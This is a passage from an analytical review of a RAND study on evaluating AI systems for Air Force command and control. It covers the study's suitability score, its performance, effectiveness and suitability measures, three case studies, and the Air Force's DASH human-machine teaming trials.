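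The early screening has to rule out systems that cannot perform the task, because the score does not measure this. With the study's ratings, alpha-beta pruning would score 196 for the MAAP, 20 points more than the MIP. But alpha-beta pruning is a method for choosing moves against an opponent, and it has no obvious way to assign tankers to missions. Walsh and colleagues do not suggest using it for this.

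An analyst also cannot compare scores between tasks, since harder tasks raise every system's total. Alpha-beta pruning would score more than twice as much for the MAAP as for chess, simply because the MAAP has higher difficulty ratings. The maximum is 108 for chess and 284 for the MAAP, so alpha-beta pruning would earn 79 percent of the available points for chess and 69 percent for the MAAP. Percentages make the totals easier to read, but a chess program would still score well at air planning.

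Walsh and colleagues concede three limits in their study, the first being that the ratings are expert judgments. They suggest that researchers could replace these with quantitative measures.

The second is that the score weights all critical pairs equally and ignores the rest. A pair with a median rating of 6 has no effect, while a 7 has the same effect as a 9. They suggest weights that vary continuously with the panel's ratings. The cutoff also makes a capability's influence depend heavily on how many characteristics call for it, an effect that continuous weights would reduce. Robustness can contribute up to 144 points on the most difficult task possible, while optimality can never contribute more than 16.

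Some characteristics also overlap. The panel's ratings for environmental clutter and stochasticity of outcomes were closely correlated (r² = 0.89), so when a task rates high on both, the scoring counts much the same need twice. Walsh and colleagues found only modest correlations overall, so the problem is limited to particular pairs of characteristics.

The third limit is that a task's characteristics can change with the situation, such as whether a commander has the initiative or is trying to seize it. Analysts could score each situation separately, but the results may not change as much as they should. If planners had weeks to produce a MAAP, the task's rating for operational tempo would fall from 2 to 0. The MIP needs only hours, so its slowness would hardly matter. The heuristic would still score higher, 171 to 156, because environment change and complexity also call for computational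 efficiency.

Walsh and colleagues defend the method as a systematic way to trace a result back to its assumptions, which is its main strength. Because the study publishes its ratings, a reader can change one and see how it affects the result. This is harder to do with a general statement that a system seems suitable.

The weights also help identify gaps in the technology, and this use does not depend on differences of a few points between systems. Robustness and assuredness have the highest average weights across the ten command processes, at 18.5 and 14.6, but the ten AI systems average only 1.5 and 2.0 on them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Walsh and colleagues recommend that the Air Force invest in both. Large language models have become much better at planning but remain difficult to verify, which strengthens the case for work on assuredness.

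### Later uses of the method

Walsh and colleagues expected the method to be useful for other military functions and services. A limited search found no independent test of the score and no later study that uses it, including in RAND's other work on AI for the Air Force and Space Force.

Some of that work addresses the same question in other ways. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) advised the Air Force to use AI only for analyzing part failures when planning its stocks of spares. They advised against using it for the larger problem of deciding which depot should send which parts to which base, because dividing the failure records among so many sites would leave an algorithm too little data to learn from. The 2021 method could be used to identify the same mismatch between a task with scarce data and a system that needs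 a lot of it, but here a verbal explanation was enough.

For *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Space Domain Awareness*, another RAND team, Nacouzi, Jacques and colleagues, selected two case studies and went straight to building a machine learning tool for each. The team's leader said Space Force analysts could use the tools immediately to track objects in orbit and warn of possible collisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Space Gets More Crowded, Space Force Needs New AI Tools*.

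A direct test of the score would compare its rankings with how well the systems perform once built. In a small example of this for the MAAP, the 2021 study's team ran the MIP and the greedy heuristic on the same sets of missions.

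## Choosing measures and testing the system

Before running a test, the analyst has to decide what would count as success. Walsh and colleagues make this the fourth step of their method and place it before development so that evaluators judge progress fairly and find deployment problems early.

### Three kinds of measure

Measures of performance show whether a system works as specified, measures of effectiveness show whether it improves the mission, and measures of suitability show whether the Air Force can deploy and support it. Measures of suitability are not used to calculate the suitability score, despite the similar name.

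The table gives examples from a scorecard that Walsh and colleagues drew up for the master air attack plan (MAAP).

| Kind of measure | Examples for the MAAP |
|---|---|
| Performance | Time to assign aircraft; percentage of invalid assignments; closeness to the best assignment |
| Effectiveness | Percentage of targets destroyed; enemy losses compared with friendly losses; time to complete the whole MAAP process |
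| Suitability | Uptime; availability of people trained to fix errors; integration with existing Air Operations Center (AOC) systems; users' ratings |

Measures of effectiveness should not depend on the type of solution. The Air Force could use the percentage of targets destroyed to judge a planning program, a larger staff or a new training course. Performance measures are easier to collect, but they only indirectly measure what the commander wants. A program might assign aircraft in seconds and still save little time if the staff have to retype its plan into another system. The scorecard therefore includes the time needed to complete the whole process.

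The scorecard has no pass marks, so an analyst has to decide how many invalid assignments are too many. It also has no entry for assuredness, which the expert panel ranked second among the eight capabilities. Walsh and colleagues write that they treat assuredness as suitability, but none of their seven suitability categories covers it directly. The closest is reliability, which includes behaving as expected with new inputs.

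Walsh and colleagues advise against judging a decision only by whether the mission succeeded, because changing conditions and the enemy's actions can hide the effects of both good and bad decisions. For example, a well-planned strike may fail because the target moved an hour earlier, or a careless one may succeed because the enemy's radar broke down.

A fairer test is whether the staff made the best choice they could with the information they had. Analysts can simulate the decision under other conditions, or compare it with historical cases or another planning process. They have to tailor these tests to each situation, and they often cannot isolate the effect of one change because many processes interact in a headquarters.

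### What defense researchers measured

To find out what military AI projects measured in practice, Walsh and colleagues reviewed 30 program announcements from 2014 to 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced military research. They found 241 metrics, with a strong emphasis on performance. Soundness and optimality together made up 62 percent of the performance measures, while robustness, which the panel ranked first, made up 10 percent.

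| Capability | Panel's ranking | Share of performance measures | Programs with at least one such measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 | 10% | 33% |
| Learning | 3 | 8% | 23% |
| Data efficiency | 5 | 6% | 17% |
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 14% | 30% |
| Soundness | 7 | 44% | 50% |
| Optimality | 8 | 18% | 53% |

The table omits assuredness and explainability because the team did not count them as measures of performance. Two team members sorted the metrics separately and at first disagreed widely, so the exact percentages depend on how one defines the categories. The gap between soundness and robustness is probably too large for differences in definition to explain.

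Walsh and colleagues offer two reasons for the mismatch. AI researchers traditionally compare systems by accuracy, which falls under soundness and optimality in the study. They also tend to show that a system works in limited conditions before testing it in a wider range. The second reason is plausible for DARPA's research programs, and the figures do not show what the Air Force would demand of a finished system.

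DARPA's emphasis on soundness is reasonable in itself, since a plan that aircraft cannot fly is useless however robust the software is. A greater worry is that two-thirds of the programs had no measure of robustness. Measuring effectiveness and suitability also requires realistic test environments. Walsh and colleagues cite a 2019 warning from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, that the Defense Department lacked tools for validating AI models.

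### Two planners and the same 50 missions

The fifth step is to build and test the candidates. For the MAAP, Walsh and colleagues compared the mixed-integer program (MIP) with the greedy heuristic on a small planning problem. It had 20 aircraft of five types at eight bases, four tankers, and 50 candidate missions, each needing one to seven aircraft. They measured a plan's quality by the total value of its scheduled missions.

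A valid plan had to give each mission its required aircraft, leave them enough fuel to get home, and allow time for maintenance before they flew again. The team assumed that all the aircraft were available all day, that any tanker could refuel any aircraft, and that refueling took no time.

The team first made 100 smaller problems by drawing ten missions at random. The MIP found the best plan every time, while the heuristic found it in 46 percent of cases but was far faster. The table shows the results for the full problem.

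| Result | Greedy heuristic | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2 seconds | 10 hours |
| Shortfall from the best possible value | 17% | 2% |
| Missions scheduled | 31 | 32 |
| High-, medium- and low-priority missions | 19, 6 and 6 | 21, 7 and 3 |
| Missions refueled per tanker flight | 2.6 | 7.5 |

Because the heuristic does not account for the resources each mission needs, it may assign many aircraft to a mission that is only slightly more valuable than one needing far fewer. The MIP compares whole plans. It also timed missions in the same area so that they could share a tanker, which would free other tankers for other work.

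Walsh and colleagues say the MIP skipped some high-priority targets to reach a larger number of lower-priority ones. Their counts do not fit this explanation well, because the MIP scheduled more high-priority missions than the heuristic and half as many low-priority ones. It may have skipped a few resource-intensive high-priority missions to fly more of the other high-priority ones. The MIP's counts also add up to 31 missions, not 32.

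The suitability score favors the heuristic, but in the test, the better choice depended on the time available. The MIP overtook the heuristic after ten minutes, and Air Force doctrine allows 24 hours for a MAAP, so a staff with this problem would normally have no reason to settle for the heuristic's plan.

The heuristic is the right choice if new targets appear and the staff need another plan within ten minutes. It may also be better for much larger problems, where the MIP could take too long to be useful. The ten-minute crossover comes from one problem on one ordinary computer, so a real planning staff would have to measure the crossover for its own problems and computers.

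The MIP's main weakness was that its plans in the first few minutes were much worse than the heuristic's. The proposed hybrid would avoid this by starting the MIP from the heuristic's plan. Walsh and colleagues report no test of the hybrid, so it is unclear whether it would shorten the ten-hour search or help only in the first ten minutes. A staff could get part of the benefit by running both programs and keeping the better plan.

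The MIP was also easy to adapt. When the team added a penalty for drawing a mission's aircraft from several bases, the average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, with no loss of total value. Plans that use fewer bases per mission would be easier to carry out when communications are poor. The team also proposed solving the problem repeatedly while gradually raising the limit on total risk, so that a commander could see how much mission value each increase in risk would add.

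These tests mainly measured performance, although tanker use is also relevant to effectiveness. No planners used either program, so the tests did not cover suitability.

### Learning with an unreliable sensor

The panel wanted robust systems that could learn, but learning systems often need very long training when their inputs are noisy. In the second case study, the team tested whether expert advice could help. They modified StarCraft II so that an aircraft had to identify two moving ground units as friendly or hostile. In the noisy version, the sensor became less accurate with distance until it was no better than chance.

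The learning agent used Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic. One part of its neural network, the actor, chose actions. Another part, the critic, estimated the value of the current situation to provide feedback on the actor's choices. Twenty copies of the agent trained at the same time and pooled what they learned.

In two of the four test conditions, the agent also received advice from a sensing algorithm. The algorithm started with a table of the sensor's error rates. For each possible move, it predicted what the sensor would report and how much that report would reduce uncertainty about the target. It recommended the most informative position, which the agent could accept or ignore.

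The team scored the agent on consecutive correct identifications, up to ten for each target. With a perfect sensor, the agent came close to the maximum of 20 after about 50 hours of game time, with or without advice. With a noisy sensor and no advice, the agent still scored below 10 after 200 hours and had not learned to observe both targets. The agent with advice scored above 10, although it learned more slowly than with a perfect sensor.

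This is a useful demonstration that built-in knowledge can help a system learn from noisy data, but the team did not test the sensing algorithm by itself, so the learning agent may have added little. The algorithm also had an exact description of the sensor's errors, which a crew facing unfamiliar jamming would not have. The targets moved in fixed circles over open ground. Walsh and colleagues list eight extensions that would bring the system closer to the work of a radar aircraft's crew, including using several sensors and accounting for terrain and fuel.

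### Planning a rescue with expert judgment

Personnel recovery has too few past cases to train a learning system, so the third case study relies on human experts for the missing knowledge. In the scenario, an aircrew disappears over unfriendly territory. The commander wants above all to recover the crew, but also to have the aircraft's sensitive equipment secured or destroyed.

The rescuers and their opponents each act in two rounds. An expert estimates how strongly each condition or action would help or hinder others, using 0.3 for a weak effect, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.9 for a strong one. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as conditions change, then calculates how likely each combination of plans is to achieve the two goals. Recovering the crew counts for 80 percent of a plan's value and dealing with the equipment for 20 percent.

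Resource limits left 30 possible plans for the rescuers and 27 for their opponents. The program searched for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The result for the rescuers was a mixture of two plans:

- **67 percent:** send surveillance drones and establish regular contact with the crew, then secure or destroy the equipment.
- **33 percent:** mobilize recovery teams, then neutralize threats to the crew.

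In such an equilibrium, both plans have the same expected value against the opponent's mixture. Choosing between them with these percentages only keeps the opponent from gaining an advantage by predicting the choice. A commander could easily misread the percentages to mean that the drone plan is twice as good as the other.

The recommendations also changed with the model's assumptions. When the opponent had no resources, the model found three equally good plans, all ending with securing or destroying the equipment. After the team removed the assumed effects of the opponent's inaction, the model recommended mobilizing recovery teams and resupplying the crew instead.

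Walsh and colleagues describe the estimates both as one expert's answers and as the product of a simplified formula, and they call the example notional. They also acknowledge assuming a perfectly rational adversary. No staff planned the same rescue without the model for comparison. The example therefore shows how planners could combine their judgments with a systematic search, but not whether doing so would improve their plans.

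### The Air Force's DASH trials

None of these case studies tested a tool with a working staff. The Air Force began such tests in April 2025 with a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of military programmers develop AI tools during short events in Las Vegas, and battle managers try them in simulated combat. The tasks are mostly tactical decisions that take minutes, unlike the daily MAAP. The Air Force's accounts do not connect the trials with the RAND study.

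The first trial covered a function called "perceive actionable entity," according to Joint Base San Antonio, which involves recognizing what in a battle calls for action and what the options are. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The tools made errors about as often as the humans did. Because the staff worked without AI first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

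In July 2025, seven teams built tools for choosing the best weapon system to use against a target. Evaluators compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools took less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options and were about as accurate as people. In one case, about 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

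Estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Col. John Ohlund, whose team led the trial, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* compared 10 seconds for an algorithm with 16 minutes for a human, a nearly hundredfold difference. Breaking Defense reported a gain of about 400-fold. That figure may reflect the number of plans as well as the time taken.

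Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No crew could check that many, so the benefit depends on how well the tools rank them. Participants told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings but sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

In the September 2025 trial, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human staff's. American, Canadian and British staff had to plan complete courses of action, such as a bomber strike with refueling and cyber support. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Henley reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Henley does not give results for the other tools or explain how evaluators judged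 viability.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. The staff also had to absorb about 20 pages of material beforehand, and one participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had carefully converted all the briefing material into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

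The trial is good evidence that AI can outperform a stressed staff on an unfamiliar problem when someone has prepared the data well. It is much weaker evidence about how AI would compare with an experienced AOC staff doing its usual work.

A larger trial in May 2026 combined tools for all three functions. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), a battle manager said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The team had also had a week to practice. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. A later trial compared runs with and without the tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or validity.

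Most of the published DASH results are measures of performance: speed, number of options, and validity, which corresponds to soundness. They do not show how close the plans came to the best possible ones or how much the tools' results varied across conditions. They cover effectiveness only partly, because the RAND study counts faster decisions and a wider choice of plans as signs of effectiveness, but the Air Force's accounts do not report whether the plans led to more targets destroyed or fewer aircraft lost in the simulations.

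The trials also covered some aspects of suitability. Researchers collected data on workload and teamwork, but the official accounts include no figures. One officer told Henley that she was skeptical at first but came to trust the tools as a starting point. She described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions." In the May 2026 trial, tools from different companies exchanged data through government software.

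The accounts do not report results for maintenance, cybersecurity or integration with the AOC's existing systems. The trials used unclassified substitutes for military networks and data, so the Air Force would need further tests on its classified networks to measure all three. An officer told Henley that the Air Force had designed the trials' framework so that it could move validated tools onto those networks.
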